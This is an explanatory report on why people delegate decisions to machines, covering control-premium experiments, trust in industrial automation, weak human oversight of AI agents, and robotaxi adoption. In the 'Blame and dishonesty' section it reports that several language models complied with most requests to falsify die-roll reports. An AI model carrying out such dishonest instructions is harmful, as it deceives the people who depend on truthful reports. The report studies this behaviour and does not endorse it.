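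Someone who valued the decision right only for the points it could earn should value the two gambles equally, since they chose the minimum that made the gambles equal. If they value the delegation gamble more, the difference is how much they were willing to give up to keep the decision.

One of the ten games that Bartling and colleagues used shows how this works. Success pays the principal 220 points under their preferred version and 190 under the agent's, and failure pays 100. An effort of 60 costs 36 points, and this is the best choice for a principal who keeps the right and cares only about average earnings:

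0.6 × 220 + 0.4 × 100 − 36 = 136 points

A principal who delegates pays nothing for effort. If the agent's effort is 40, the principal can expect

0.4 × 190 + 0.6 × 100 = 136 points

So a principal who is indifferent to risk and to control should set the minimum at 40. If a principal sets it at 65 instead, the gamble they face by keeping the right is still worth 136 points, but the delegation gamble is worth 0.65 × 190 + 0.35 × 100 = 158.5. Keeping the right is therefore worth 22.5 points to this person, or about 17% of the value of the control gamble. Setting the minimum this high can also lose them money, because a self-interested agent would choose an effort of only 60. That falls short of the minimum, so the principal keeps a decision worth 136 points when delegating would have brought in 154.

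As in the imagined example, the average premium in the experiment was about 17%, and a large majority of participants placed some positive value on the right to decide.

The second part accounts for differences in people's taste for risk. The control gamble in the example pays either 184 or 64 points, a wider spread than the delegation gamble's 190 or 100. Someone who enjoys risk might therefore demand a high minimum without caring about control. But that person would also value the control gamble highly when it came up again, and the calculated premium would be zero.

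One weakness of the method is that people must find their own point of indifference in a rather abstract game. Some may have treated the minimum as a standard that any decent agent should meet, although the agent never saw it. Bartling and colleagues tried to limit such confusion by showing principals both resulting gambles and letting them revise their answers.

*The Control Premium* (Owens, Grossman and Fackler, 2014) used a simpler task and also found that people pay for control. Participants chose whether their payment would depend on their own answer to a quiz question or on a partner's answer to a different one. They separately reported how likely they thought each answer was to be right. Given these beliefs, participants would have maximized their expected earnings by betting on themselves 56.4% of the time, but they did so 64.9% of the time. The average participant was willing to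 sacrifice between 8% and 15% of their expected earnings to keep control.

Overconfidence also makes people bet on themselves. In an earlier version of *The Control Premium*, participants were 20% more likely to choose control than money-maximisers with accurate beliefs would be. Overconfidence accounted for part of this difference, but 34% of it could only come from the control premium.

The quiz is much like the forecasting tasks in which people tied their bonus to either a statistical model or themselves. People also favour themselves over a human partner, so some participants in those studies would have bet on themselves whatever the alternative was. That preference probably doesn't explain all of their choices. People who bet on their own airline rankings gave up nearly 40% of what the model would have earned them, although few would have known the loss was that large.

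### Blame and dishonesty

These games leave out some attractions of delegation, such as the chance that somebody else may take the blame. In an experiment by Bartling and Fischbacher (2012), a participant could divide money fairly or unfairly, or leave the choice to someone else, and those who lost out could punish the people responsible. Delegating an unfair choice shifted much of the punishment to the delegate. People seem to know that delegation can help them in this way. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* describes an experiment by Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber in which people choosing an agent to share out money for them tended to choose the one who would give away least.

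In *Hiding Behind Machines*, Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2021) tested whether delegating to a machine also shifts blame away from the decision-maker. At a German university, 149 participants solved logic puzzles and then decided whether their own answers or a delegate's would determine a third person's pay. For some the delegate was another participant, and for others it was an algorithm programmed to make as many errors as the participants did. The third person could then raise or lower the decision-maker's pay by up to €4 for each possible combination of choice and outcome.

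In the machine group, people whose own work had failed still received about €0.85 on average, while those whose algorithm had failed received €1.30. In the human group, delegating made almost no difference. People received €0.73 after their own failure and €0.83 after their delegate's. The difference in the machine group is only just statistically significant, and it is the only significant result among four such comparisons, so it needs replication.

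Participants didn't take much advantage of this leniency. In the machine group, 56% delegated, compared with 46% in the human group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Their choices mostly tracked how many mistakes they thought they had made.

Blame can therefore raise or lower k. An employee may get into trouble for failing to check an agent's work, or may be blamed less because the software made the mistake. This presumably depends on whether other people think the employee should have been checking, and Feier and colleagues' participants could not check.

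Delegating can also make it easier to behave badly. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (*Nature*, 2025), Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues had people roll a die ten times in private and paid them one cent per point reported. Honest reporting would earn about 35 cents, and reporting a six every time would earn 60. In the first study, some of the 597 participants reported their own rolls, and the rest gave instructions to a machine that reported for them.

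| Who reported the rolls | What the participant did | Honest participants |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | Typed in each result | 95% |
| A machine that follows rules | Specified which number to report for each roll | About 75% |
| A machine that learns from examples | Chose honest, partly inflated or all-sixes training data | About 50% |
| A machine that pursues a goal | Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

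People arranged to get false reports more often the less explicitly they had to ask for them. The figure for the goal dial may overstate this somewhat, because Köbis and colleagues counted any setting short of full accuracy as at least partial cheating, and someone who moved the dial one notch may not have thought of it as lying. But honesty also fell by about 20 points when participants had to write out the false numbers themselves, a drop the researchers had not expected.

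This had little effect on how many people delegated, although it looks like a strong reason to do so. In a second study with 801 participants, those in the machine groups could choose to report their own rolls instead. Köbis and colleagues predicted that more people would delegate when the interface let them be vague, but about half delegated whichever interface they had. The vague interfaces did change what people asked for.

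When 390 participants wrote instructions in ordinary language for both a human and a machine agent, about a quarter of the instructions requested some cheating, with no significant difference between the two. About half of the human agents who received a request for full cheating refused, even though they were paid to comply. When Köbis and colleagues gave the same kind of request to language models, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied 98% of the time, and Llama 3.3 complied 79% of the time. Of the changes tested, adding an explicit ban on false reports to the instructions reduced compliance most. All four models are now old, so these rates are weak evidence about current agents.

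### Human and machine delegates

People may dislike handing decisions to anyone, but most direct comparisons suggest that they don't dislike handing them to a machine more than to another person.

Candrian and Scherer (2022), in *Rise of the machines*, start from the finding that people delegate too little to other people, partly because delegating means losing control. Their participants were more willing to delegate to an AI than to a person, particularly when a decision involved losses. In *Putting a Human in the Loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024), when people had to delegate a decision completely, 66% chose an algorithm over an equally accurate human.

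In *Delegating in the Age of AI*, Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf measured each participant's willingness to delegate to an AI and, separately, to another person, because a choice between the two can't show whether people would rather keep the decision. They ran one laboratory experiment on hiring and one on forecasting, both with real money at stake. Participants delegated too little to either, even after learning that the delegate performed better than they did, but they were more willing to delegate to the AI. Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf conclude that apparent distrust of algorithms may largely be a reluctance to give up decisions in general.

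This result is the most useful one here for explaining why users accept advice but withhold authority. It implies that even if a company persuaded users that its agent was better than they are, and better than a human assistant, many of them might still want to decide for themselves.

The evidence is mixed on whether moral decisions are an exception. Feier and colleagues cite an experiment by Gogoll and Uhl (2018) that found a strong aversion to letting algorithms perform tasks that affected a third person's earnings. Their own experiment, which also involved a third person's earnings, found no such aversion once participants could see that the algorithm was as good as the human. In *Trusting machines with morality*, Hüholt and Szech (2026) report two experiments with 5,639 people and also present their results as a challenge to the view that people want humans to make moral decisions.

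The source of the premium may explain why it is not much higher for machines. *On the roots of the intrinsic value of decision rights* (2020) reports experiments in France and Japan that separated three possible motives: power over others, independence from others, and self-reliance. Participants in both countries valued control, but self-reliance was the only motive with a significant effect. People who want power over others, or independence from them, should mind delegating to software less than delegating to a person, but those who want to rely on themselves lose just as much either way.

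### Stakes and experience

To test whether people stop valuing control when more money is at stake, Bartling and colleagues had them play each of five games at two payoff levels, one twice as high as the other. The premium they placed on control rose with the stakes, as one would expect if people value control in proportion to what a decision is worth. These were laboratory payments, and nobody knows whether the percentage holds for decisions about a house or a pension.

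If the 8% to 15% premium that Owens and colleagues measured did hold for ordinary purchases, it would be large compared with the value of the time an agent saves. Suppose a good flight booking is worth $50 more to a traveller than its price. The traveller would give up $4 to $7.50 to make the choice personally. The earlier example valued the time needed to check a booking at $1, so this traveller would keep checking even if the agent never made a mistake. This calculation probably overstates the problem, since people who choose flights for work every week are unlikely to enjoy it as much as quiz participants enjoy betting on themselves.

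People delegate more with practice, up to a point. Fehr and colleagues ran a version of the card game with 50 rounds instead of 10 and a larger reward for delegating. Delegation rose over roughly the first half and then levelled off, averaging 56.5% in the last 25 rounds. By then many principals had settled into a habit, and 14 of the 32 never changed their decision again. Some had learned that delegating pays, but others still hadn't after two and a half hours. The average therefore combines people who delegate readily with people who hardly ever do.

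*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) reports survey evidence that people who had already used AI for a task wanted more of that task automated, as did people who expected to save money. People who feared losing personal fulfilment wanted less automation. Past use may make people want more automation, but people who like automation are also more likely to have tried it.

Many survey respondents wrote that they wanted an AI to do most of the work while they kept oversight, approval or the final say. In Sele and Chugunova's experiment, the share of participants choosing the algorithm rose by 7 percentage points when they could monitor and adjust its recommendations before they took effect. But their adjustments made the final decisions less accurate, and they were less likely to step in when a recommendation was badly wrong.

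## Operators and automatic control: trust in plants and cockpits

The participants in these experiments made at most a few dozen decisions about whether to delegate, and none of their choices could cause an accident. Plant operators and pilots routinely hand control to machines and take it back. Unlike the economic experiments, research on how they do this also covers what happens to people's ability to do a job, or even check it, once a machine has taken it over.

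### Trust minus self-confidence

In the early 1990s, John Lee and Neville Moray had people run a simulated plant for pasteurising orange juice. *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators' Reliance on Automation* (Gao and Lee, 2006) describes a later version. Operators had to produce as much juice as they could without burning or recycling any. They controlled two pumps and a heater, and could switch between manual and automatic control at any time. Lee and Moray introduced faults of different sizes and had the operators rate both their trust in the automatic controllers and their confidence in their own manual control.

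Operators' trust in automatic control declined gradually after a fault appeared and took time to recover once the fault was gone. Their choices also depended on their confidence in themselves. They tended to use automatic control when they trusted it more than they trusted themselves, and manual control when they trusted it less. Lee's doctoral thesis, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, reports four experiments in which a model based on this idea explained 60.9% to 86.5% of the variation in people's use of automation. Some of that fit probably comes from habit and temperament, since use also depended on what operators had just been doing and on their individual biases.

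Gao and Lee's model shows how the difference between trust and self-confidence plays out over time. After each trial, trust moves part of the way towards what the automation can currently do:

new trust = (1 − s) × old trust + s × current capability

They set s at 0.5, a value that had fitted earlier data on trust from a similar task. In the model, operators switch to manual control when trust falls more than 0.27 below self-confidence, and back to automatic when it rises more than 0.27 above. Suppose an operator's self-confidence stays at 0.60, and the automatic controller is faulty in trials 1 to 3 and works properly from trial 4. Leaving out the model's random fluctuations, this happens:

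| Trial | Controller's capability | Trust afterwards | Trust minus self-confidence | Operator's choice for the next trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.30 | Automatic |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.55 | −0.05 | Automatic |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.38 | −0.22 | Automatic |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.29 | −0.31 | Manual |
| 4 | 0.90 | 0.59 | −0.01 | Manual |
| 5 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.15 | Manual |
| 6 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.22 | Manual |
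| 7 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.26 | Manual |
| 8 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.28 | Automatic |

The operator keeps using a bad controller for three trials and then leaves a good one switched off for five. An operator with a self-confidence of 0.90 would have switched to manual after the first faulty trial and never returned to automatic control, because trust in this controller can't rise above 0.90. Staying in manual would be reasonable if the operator were that good, but a serious mistake if not. The national security professionals who ignored algorithmic advice and forecast less accurately than the public may have made the same mistake.

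The example assumes that the operator can see how well the controller works even while it is off. Gao and Lee point out that this depends on the kind of automation. Air traffic controllers can see whether a radar is working even when they don't rely on it, but you can only find out whether a photocopier sorts pages properly by letting it sort some. This may be one reason people trust AI advice sooner than AI action. A traveller who ignores an assistant's suggested flight can still learn later that it was the better one, but one who never lets an agent pay gets no evidence about how it handles payments. A bad first impression can therefore persist after the fault that caused it has been fixed.

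Some operators also seemed to prefer manual control for its own sake. Lee and Moray (1992), in *Operators' reliance on automation during the control of a semi-automatic process*, found that operators switched to manual when a fault made automatic control impossible, but very few switched to automatic when disturbances interfered with manual control. The others kept controlling the process manually even when this led to a catastrophic failure, although engaging the automation took no more keystrokes than a manual command. This looks like the control premium in an industrial setting. However, Gao and Lee report a bias towards automatic control in the same kind of task. Every trial in the experiment they modelled began in automatic mode, which may account for some of that bias.

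More recent experiments support the basic finding. Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, had people manage a simulated warehouse and, in other experiments, pick out hostile ships. People with more trust in the automation and less confidence in themselves used it more. But across earlier studies that measured both trust and dependence on automation, Patton found an average correlation of only 0.13, so trust explained less than 2% of the variation in dependence. Some studies found a much closer link, including an experiment by Muir and Moray (1996) in which the correlation was 0.71.

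A survey that asks people only how much they trust AI is probably a poor guide to what they will delegate, because it leaves out how good they think they are at the task themselves. Their self-confidence can depend on whether they learned the task manually first. Patton cites a 2000 study in which operators were more self-confident if they had done the task by hand before using the automation.

### Misuse, disuse and appropriate trust

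Parasuraman and Riley (1997) gave the field its standard terms for the ways people rely on automation. "Use" is voluntarily switching automation on or off. "Misuse" is relying on it too much, and "disuse" is neglecting it when it would help. "Abuse" is when designers and managers automate a function without due regard for how this affects the performance of the people who work with it.

Experience with automation affects how much people use it. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) describes a study by Riley in which pilots relied on automation more than students did, presumably because pilots work with it every day.

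The grounding of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* in June 1995 is a well-known case of misuse. The ship was sailing from Bermuda to Boston on an autopilot that took its position from a GPS unit. Shortly after departure, the unit lost its satellite signal because the antenna had come away from its cable, and it switched to dead reckoning, which estimates position from speed and heading (Ladkin, Sanders and Stuphorn, 2003). The autopilot followed the estimated position until the ship ran onto a shoal near Nantucket. According to the NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1997), a letter from the US accident investigators to the cruise line, the ship was about 17 miles from where the watch officers thought it was. None of the 1,509 people on board was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. The investigators blamed the officers' overreliance on the automated bridge, along with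 failures by the company.

Parasuraman and Riley name false alarms as a common cause of disuse. In 1987, a passenger train hit a set of freight locomotives near Chase, Maryland, and 16 people died. Someone had muted a warning whistle in the freight crew's cab with tape. People often silence alarms that keep going off for no reason, and even a very accurate alarm can produce mostly false alarms if real faults are rare. Suppose an alarm catches 99% of faults and goes off wrongly in 1% of normal cases, and one case in a thousand is a fault. Out of 100,000 cases, it will sound for 99 of the 100 faults and for 999 of the 99,900 normal cases, so about 10 in 11 alarms will be false. The same arithmetic applies to an AI agent that asks for approval whenever an action looks slightly unusual.

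Lee and See argue that people's trust in automation should match what the automation can do. They define trust as the attitude that an agent will help achieve a person's goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability, and they distinguish three ways trust can be appropriate.

Calibration, resolution and specificity describe how well trust matches a system's capability. Trust is calibrated when its level fits the level of capability. Resolution is how much trust changes when capability differs, so a user who trusts two booking agents almost equally, although one makes ten times as many errors, has poor resolution. Specificity means that trust attaches to particular functions and moments. A traveller might trust an agent to compare fares but not to check visa rules, and trust it less during a strike. If a product has only a single switch for letting an agent act, a traveller who distrusts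 the agent on visas has to refuse its help with payments too.

People inclined to trust are not necessarily worse at noticing failures. Lee and See cite a 1993 study by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman, which used a questionnaire to measure people's potential for complacency about automation. When the automation's reliability stayed constant, high scorers detected 53.4% of its failures and the others detected 18.7%. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to the evidence, though they say this needs more research.

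### What operators lose when the machine chooses

Relying on automation changes people, which is a problem even when their trust in it is perfectly calibrated. Onnasch, Wickens, Li and Manzey (2014) combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. They counted a system as more automated if it covered later stages of the task or did more within a stage. Because few of the experiments reported effect sizes, they ranked the conditions in each experiment by automation and by outcome, then calculated how closely the two rankings matched. A value of 1 means that more automation always went with a higher score, and −1 means that it always went with a lower one.

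| Outcome | Experiments | Average rank correlation with more automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | 0.51 |
| Workload reported by operators | 12 | −0.24 |
| Operators' awareness of the situation | 11 | −0.29 |
| Performance after the automation breaks down | 9 | −0.34 |

More automation helped when everything worked, and it probably reduced workload, although that result is borderline. It also left people less aware of what was going on and worse at taking over. Onnasch and colleagues compare this to felling trees, because a taller tree falls harder.

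The trade-off was sharper in the six experiments that compared automation that only gathers or analyses information with automation that helps select an action. The correlation there was 0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. Onnasch and colleagues favour the explanation that choosing an action keeps people aware of the situation. To decide which valve to close, an operator has to work out what the plant is doing, and can use that knowledge if the automation fails a minute later. An operator who is given the answer can skip this step. Similarly, people in memory experiments remember words better when they have produced the words themselves.

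The −0.90 warrants some caution because it appears to come from only two of the six experiments. Most participants in the 18 experiments were students, and Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that results like these can predict performance in complex workplaces such as real plants, which they consider different in kind from simple systems. The direction of the effect is plausible, but its size is not a reliable forecast for a control room or an office.

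If the effect is real, some people who accept advice and withhold authority are making a sensible choice, even when the agent is excellent. The rule for handing over decisions can include this. Let R be the extra loss from an error when the person who has to fix it has been out of touch. Handing over is then better only when

c > e × d × L + e × R + k

In the earlier booking example, a check cost $1 and an error rate of 0.5% made the right-hand side $0.75, so the user handed over the booking. If R is $100, the right-hand side rises to $1.25 and the user keeps checking. For a flight, R is probably small, because a traveller can usually fix a wrong booking with an hour on the phone. R could be much larger than L for someone who has to take over a chemical plant, or a payroll system that an agent has been running for a year.

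The experiments support some kinds of advice more than others. The losses that Onnasch and colleagues found grew once the automation began to select the action, before it had authority to act. An assistant that recommends one flight and waits for approval is already selecting the action, even though the traveller makes the final decision. An assistant that lists three flights with their prices and connections leaves the selection to the traveller, so it better suits people who want to stay able to take over.

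### When approval becomes a formality

Keeping the final say protects people only if they continue to use it. Bainbridge (1983) observed that automation leaves the operator with two jobs, monitoring the system and taking over (or calling someone more experienced) when it goes wrong. Taking over requires manual skill and diagnosing a fault requires understanding, and operators lose both without practice, an effect Bainbridge counted among the "ironies of automation". *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) applies the idea to AI agents, arguing that people find it harder to intervene reliably as the system becomes more capable.

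Researchers call it "complacency" when people monitor reliable automation too little. Lee and See mention pilots who trusted an autopilot so much that they did not take over even as it crashed their Airbus. In Muir and Moray's experiments, operators monitored automation less the more they trusted it. Patton found an average correlation of −0.31 between trust and monitoring across studies.

Checking less is often reasonable. By the rule above, a check is worth e × d × L, apart from any value it has in keeping the person in practice. If an agent errs once in a thousand bookings, a check catches half of the errors, and an error costs $100, each check is worth 5 cents, which doesn't justify spending ten minutes on it. But people may also stop checking the rare cases where L is large, because those cases look like all the others. A person who approves everything loses most of the protection of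 a check but is still responsible for the result. The most familiar example is approving permission prompts out of habit.

Studies of language-model agents find the same pattern. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed Python programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was either correct, defective in a way that made the checks fail, or silently defective, so that it still passed them. Participants readily identified the faulty code when the checks failed, but often missed silent defects while feeling highly confident. They checked the code, but their checks were too generic to expose the problem, and some participants saw evidence of the defect and misread it.

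The experiment is small and participants had little to lose, so it may exaggerate how careless programmers are with their own projects. But it shows that neither activity nor confidence is a good sign of effective oversight. Before the experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular AI users. One described checking the system's work at first and then deciding, "I can offload this. Let it do it." Another became careful again after an AI cited an article that did not exist. As agents improve, such obvious failures become rarer, and users get fewer reminders to look closely.

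Better displays may not solve the problem of missed errors. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three studies of people supervising an agent that operates a computer. Participants missed small errors, and a new interface made them faster and more confident but not more accurate.

Involving users earlier also has limits. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), users edited an agent's plan for everyday tasks such as itineraries and currency transactions, then followed its execution step by step. Users could wrongly trust a plan because it looked plausible. The agent ran on GPT-3.5, so its error rate is a poor guide to current systems, but a better model's mistakes are likely to look even more plausible.

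Organisations rely heavily on people to supervise AI agents. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study by Pan and colleagues of 86 deployed agent systems, in which 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened and 74% relied mainly on people to evaluate the results. Systems with similar accuracy can need different amounts of human review. In another study the paper cites, two systems differed by only 0.3 points in accuracy when working alone, but reaching 76% reliability required people to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's. One likely reason is that the second system was better at identifying which of its answers needed review.

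Figures like these measure how much people review, and a review that misses the error takes as much effort as one that catches it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* recommends measuring the quality of oversight from people's behaviour. An employer could, for example, plant known errors in an agent's work and count how many its reviewers catch. That would give an estimate of d, which approval logs and reviewers' confidence can't provide.

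## Driverless taxis: what people say and what they ride

A passenger in a driverless taxi enters a destination, and the car makes every driving decision until they get out. The passenger has nothing to approve, whereas someone who has been approving an agent's work without reading it can always start reading again. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, opened such a service to the public in the Phoenix area in 2020. It is the longest-running public test of whether people will let an AI system do a physical task in which a mistake can kill them.

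### Fear in the surveys

The American Automobile Association (AAA), a motoring organisation, has asked US drivers about self-driving cars since 2016. Its method has changed, so only the figures from 2021 onwards are comparable, according to AutoVision News' *AVs Fail To Gain Consumer Trust*. Motor1's *Majority of Drivers Are Afraid of Autonomous Cars, Study Says* gives the results up to 2024, and InsideEVs those for 2025:

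| Year | Afraid | Unsure | Trust self-driving cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 55% | 30% | 15% |
| 2023 | 68% | 23% | 9% |
| 2024 | 66% | 25% | 9% |
| 2025 | 61% | 26% | 13% |

The 2025 survey in Puma's AAA report, *Fear in Self-Driving Vehicles Persists*, covered 888 drivers and had a margin of error of 4.4 points. The fall in fear since 2024 could therefore be chance, but the jump between 2022 and 2023 is too large to be. In the 2025 survey, 53% of drivers said they would not choose to ride in a robotaxi.

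Fear was also high under the older methods, at 78% in early 2017 (Fortune, 2017). Insurance Journal's *American Drivers Grow More Afraid of Driverless Vehicles* (2018) puts it at 63% in late 2017 and 73% in May 2018, two months after an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona.

Drivers are much keener on automation that leaves them driving. In 2025, 64% told AAA that they would definitely or probably want automatic emergency braking in their next car. That system has authority to brake without the driver's approval, though only for a moment and only to prevent a crash. People who want it are therefore willing to let a machine act without their approval in some cases. They seem to object to a machine that takes over the whole trip.

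The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Trends in U.S. Drivers' Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (2026) draws on a separate annual survey that uses the car industry's levels of automation. A Level 2 car steers and controls its own speed while the driver stays in charge. A Level 4 car drives itself under some conditions without the driver's attention, and a Level 5 car does so anywhere. Trust in Level 2 rose over the period, while trust in Levels 4 and 5 fell. Comfort with Level 5 robotaxis also fell, but comfort with Level 5 subways and trains increased. Wanting control doesn't explain this difference well, because passengers have never driven the train or the taxi.

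Fear of malfunction explains more, and it was the most common worry at every level of automation. In 2025, 80.6% of drivers were extremely or very concerned about it at Level 5. At Level 2, 47.2% had this worry, compared with 32.6% who worried about a lack of control. In the hand-over rule's terms, drivers mention e more often than k, although we can't tell from a list of worries which ones would change a decision.

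The Foundation also followed 316 drivers who answered both early and late in the period. Of those who first preferred Level 4 or 5, about 57% later chose a lower level. Some of this shift is probably noise rather than disillusionment, because anyone who starts at Level 5 can only stay or move down, and nearly half of those who started at Level 0 moved up.

### The rides

California makes robotaxi companies report their trips, so its figures are the best available. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, counts 1,528,823 driverless Waymo rides there in September 2026, which is 50% more than a year before. The weekly figures, with the first worked back from that growth rate, are:

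| Period | Waymo rides per week in California |
|---|---|
| September 2025 | about 238,000 |
| April 2026 | 330,400 |
| June 2026 | about 315,000 |
| July and August 2026 | about 288,000 |
| September 2026 | about 357,000 |

Waymo's growth is slowing. In August 2024, it was giving about 100,000 paid rides a week across all its cities, so its California rides must have grown by more than 80% a year on average since then. The 8% gain between April and September 2026 is equivalent to only about 20% a year.

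*4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026) reports that Waymo operated in 13 metropolitan areas by 1 September. The company doesn't publish its fleet size in each city, but *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026) cites Bloomberg estimates of more than 1,200 cars in San Francisco, 900 in Los Angeles and 500 in Phoenix. The minimums for all the cities add up to about 3,600. InsideEVs puts the national total at nearly half a million paid rides a week. That figure may now be too low. California has roughly 58% of the cars, and if cars elsewhere are as busy, the total is about 610,000 rides a week.

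Americans' general impression of Waymo worsened during 2026, but more of them considered using it, according to YouGov's *Tracking Waymo's appeal*.

Refusing a ride counts as algorithm aversion only if the cars drive better than people. Briefly's *Americans Are Warming Up To Robotaxis* reports Waymo's claim that its cars have 90% fewer crashes and 82% fewer airbag deployments than the average human driver, but also notes that Waymos have been in fatal crashes. Waymo has an obvious interest in these comparisons. Hubbard finds 201 collisions in the state data for the third quarter of 2026, or 6.0 per million miles, the lowest rate in seven quarters. This count includes any contact, however minor, so it isn't comparable with human crash rates based on police reports. It does show that the cars improved while most Americans remained uncomfortable with them.

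### Riders and everyone else

Bishop (2026), in *5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car*, reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults from February 2026. Among people who had ridden in a driverless car, 40% felt extremely or very comfortable with the idea of riding in one, compared with 5% of people who hadn't. Batur and Pendyala, in *America meets the self-driving car*, surveyed 8,567 adults at about the same time and found that 7% had ridden in one. Using a looser definition of comfort that included "somewhat comfortable", they found that 72% of riders would be comfortable riding alone, compared with 21% of non-riders.

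People who weren't already afraid of driverless taxis are more likely to try one, and this self-selection could account for the whole gap in comfort between riders and non-riders. If riding changed nobody's mind, people who were already very comfortable would have to be about nine times as likely to have ridden as everyone else to produce Pew's figures. That difference is large but possible, since Batur and Pendyala found that people aged 25 to 44 were more than ten times as likely to have ridden as those over 65, and people with graduate degrees nearly six times as likely as those with some college.

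Comparing cities avoids part of this problem, because few people choose where to live based on robotaxis. In a survey that InsideEVs describes, about 30% of parents in Waymo's service areas said they would let their children ride in a robotaxi, compared with 12% of parents in cities without Waymo. But Waymo chose where to launch, and parents in San Francisco may have been more open to the idea before Waymo launched there. A better test would be to offer free rides to a random half of a group of non-riders and survey everyone again afterwards.

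Three in four Americans want to be able to take manual control of a self-driving car if something goes wrong, and Batur and Pendyala found that riders want this as much as non-riders. The riders still got into robotaxis, which don't let passengers take the wheel. They presumably do want control, but it mattered less to them than getting the ride.

Widespread refusal also has little effect on a service this small. In Pew's survey, 7% of all adults said they would be extremely or very comfortable in a driverless car. In a metropolitan area with 3 million adults, that is 210,000 people, who would take 30,000 rides a day if each rode once a week. Waymo's California cars each give at most about 24 rides a day, based on Bloomberg's fleet estimates, so these riders could keep about 1,250 cars busy, roughly as many as Waymo has in San Francisco. Rides can therefore grow by 50% a year even if no one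 who is afraid of driverless cars changes their mind.

The ride count is weak evidence about the majority. It counts rides, not people, so frequent riders may account for much of it. The riders are also younger, richer and better educated than average. We can't tell from their behaviour whether the 43% of adults who told Pew they would be "not at all" comfortable will ever take a driverless taxi.

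### What held growth back

In the early years, Waymo's main constraints were building software that could drive with nobody at the wheel and then getting permission to charge for rides, not finding customers. California's Public Utilities Commission did not let Waymo and its rival Cruise sell driverless rides at all hours across San Francisco until August 2023. Even then, Waymo kept a waiting list in the city until June 2024, so more people wanted rides than it was prepared to serve.

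In Los Angeles, limited supply can easily be mistaken for reluctance to ride. *USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars* (2026) reports that only 5% of 1,280 county residents surveyed in spring 2026 had recently used a driverless ride service, and many were sceptical of the cars' safety. But Waymo's service there covered only about 120 square miles in a county of more than 4,000.

By the summer of 2026, driverless taxis faced several limits at once. One was still performance, or at least caution about it. Waymo stopped driving on freeways for more than two months, and rides dipped over the same period. Its remote staff also had to help stopped cars 161,824 times in the third quarter, about 4 times per 100 rides, and this work grows with the miles driven.

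Permits became less of a constraint in mid-August, when California approved an expansion to 18 counties. Waymo planned to enter them gradually. *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026) describes an October expansion into areas from Nashville to the Bay Area. New territory takes preparation, including mapping, but the public data don't show how much of the delay this causes.

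The evidence is mixed on whether driverless taxis are in short supply. Waymo (2026) began selling a monthly membership in June that lets its most frequent riders skip the line, which is useful only if riders sometimes have to wait for a car. Yet 47.9% of its California miles in the third quarter had no rider aboard, up from 41.1% in the second. Cars may be scarce at some times, such as Friday evenings, and idle at others, such as Tuesday mornings. Hubbard suggests that the fleet may have grown faster than demand, or that some empty cars were preparing for new areas. If the fleet did outgrow demand, the number of willing customers is starting to limit ridership in California, and surveys of the reluctant majority will matter more.

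### How Cruise lost its authority

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her too, stopped, and then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. Three weeks later, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars, calling the cars unsafe and accusing the company of misrepresenting safety information, since regulators had not at first learned about the dragging. Cruise then halted driverless operations nationwide and recalled the software in 950 cars. Its chief executive resigned, and the company cut about a quarter of its staff. In 2024 Cruise admitted to filing a false report about the crash, and that December General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business.

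Passengers had very little to do with the suspension. The operators in Lee and Moray's plant lost trust gradually after a fault and could restore automatic control whenever they liked, but Cruise's riders lost the service overnight, whatever they thought of it. A regulator that doubts a human taxi driver can suspend one licence, but every Cruise car ran the same software, so a fault in one was a reason to stop them all. Because Cruise also concealed the dragging, it is impossible to tell how long the suspension would have lasted if the company had been open about it.

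The regulators' distrust did not extend to Waymo, which kept its permits and kept growing. The crash also had no visible effect on AAA's figures. AAA had published the 68% figure for 2023 months before the crash, and the next figure was 66%. Carey nevertheless blames recent incidents for the public's concern in *Fear of Self-Driving Cars Persists as Industry Faces an Uncertain Future*, AAA's release on the 2024 survey. A single incident can end a company's authority to act without making the public noticeably more afraid.

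### Owners who still have to watch the road

A robotaxi passenger hands over authority once per trip, for perhaps 15 minutes, and the company is responsible for the driving. In a private car running Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), by contrast, the person behind the wheel is responsible at all times, because it is a Level 2 system. It steers, brakes and changes lanes without the driver's confirmation, and some owners use it for 95% of their trips, according to TechSpot's *Some Tesla owners are using Full Self-Driving for 95% of their trips*.

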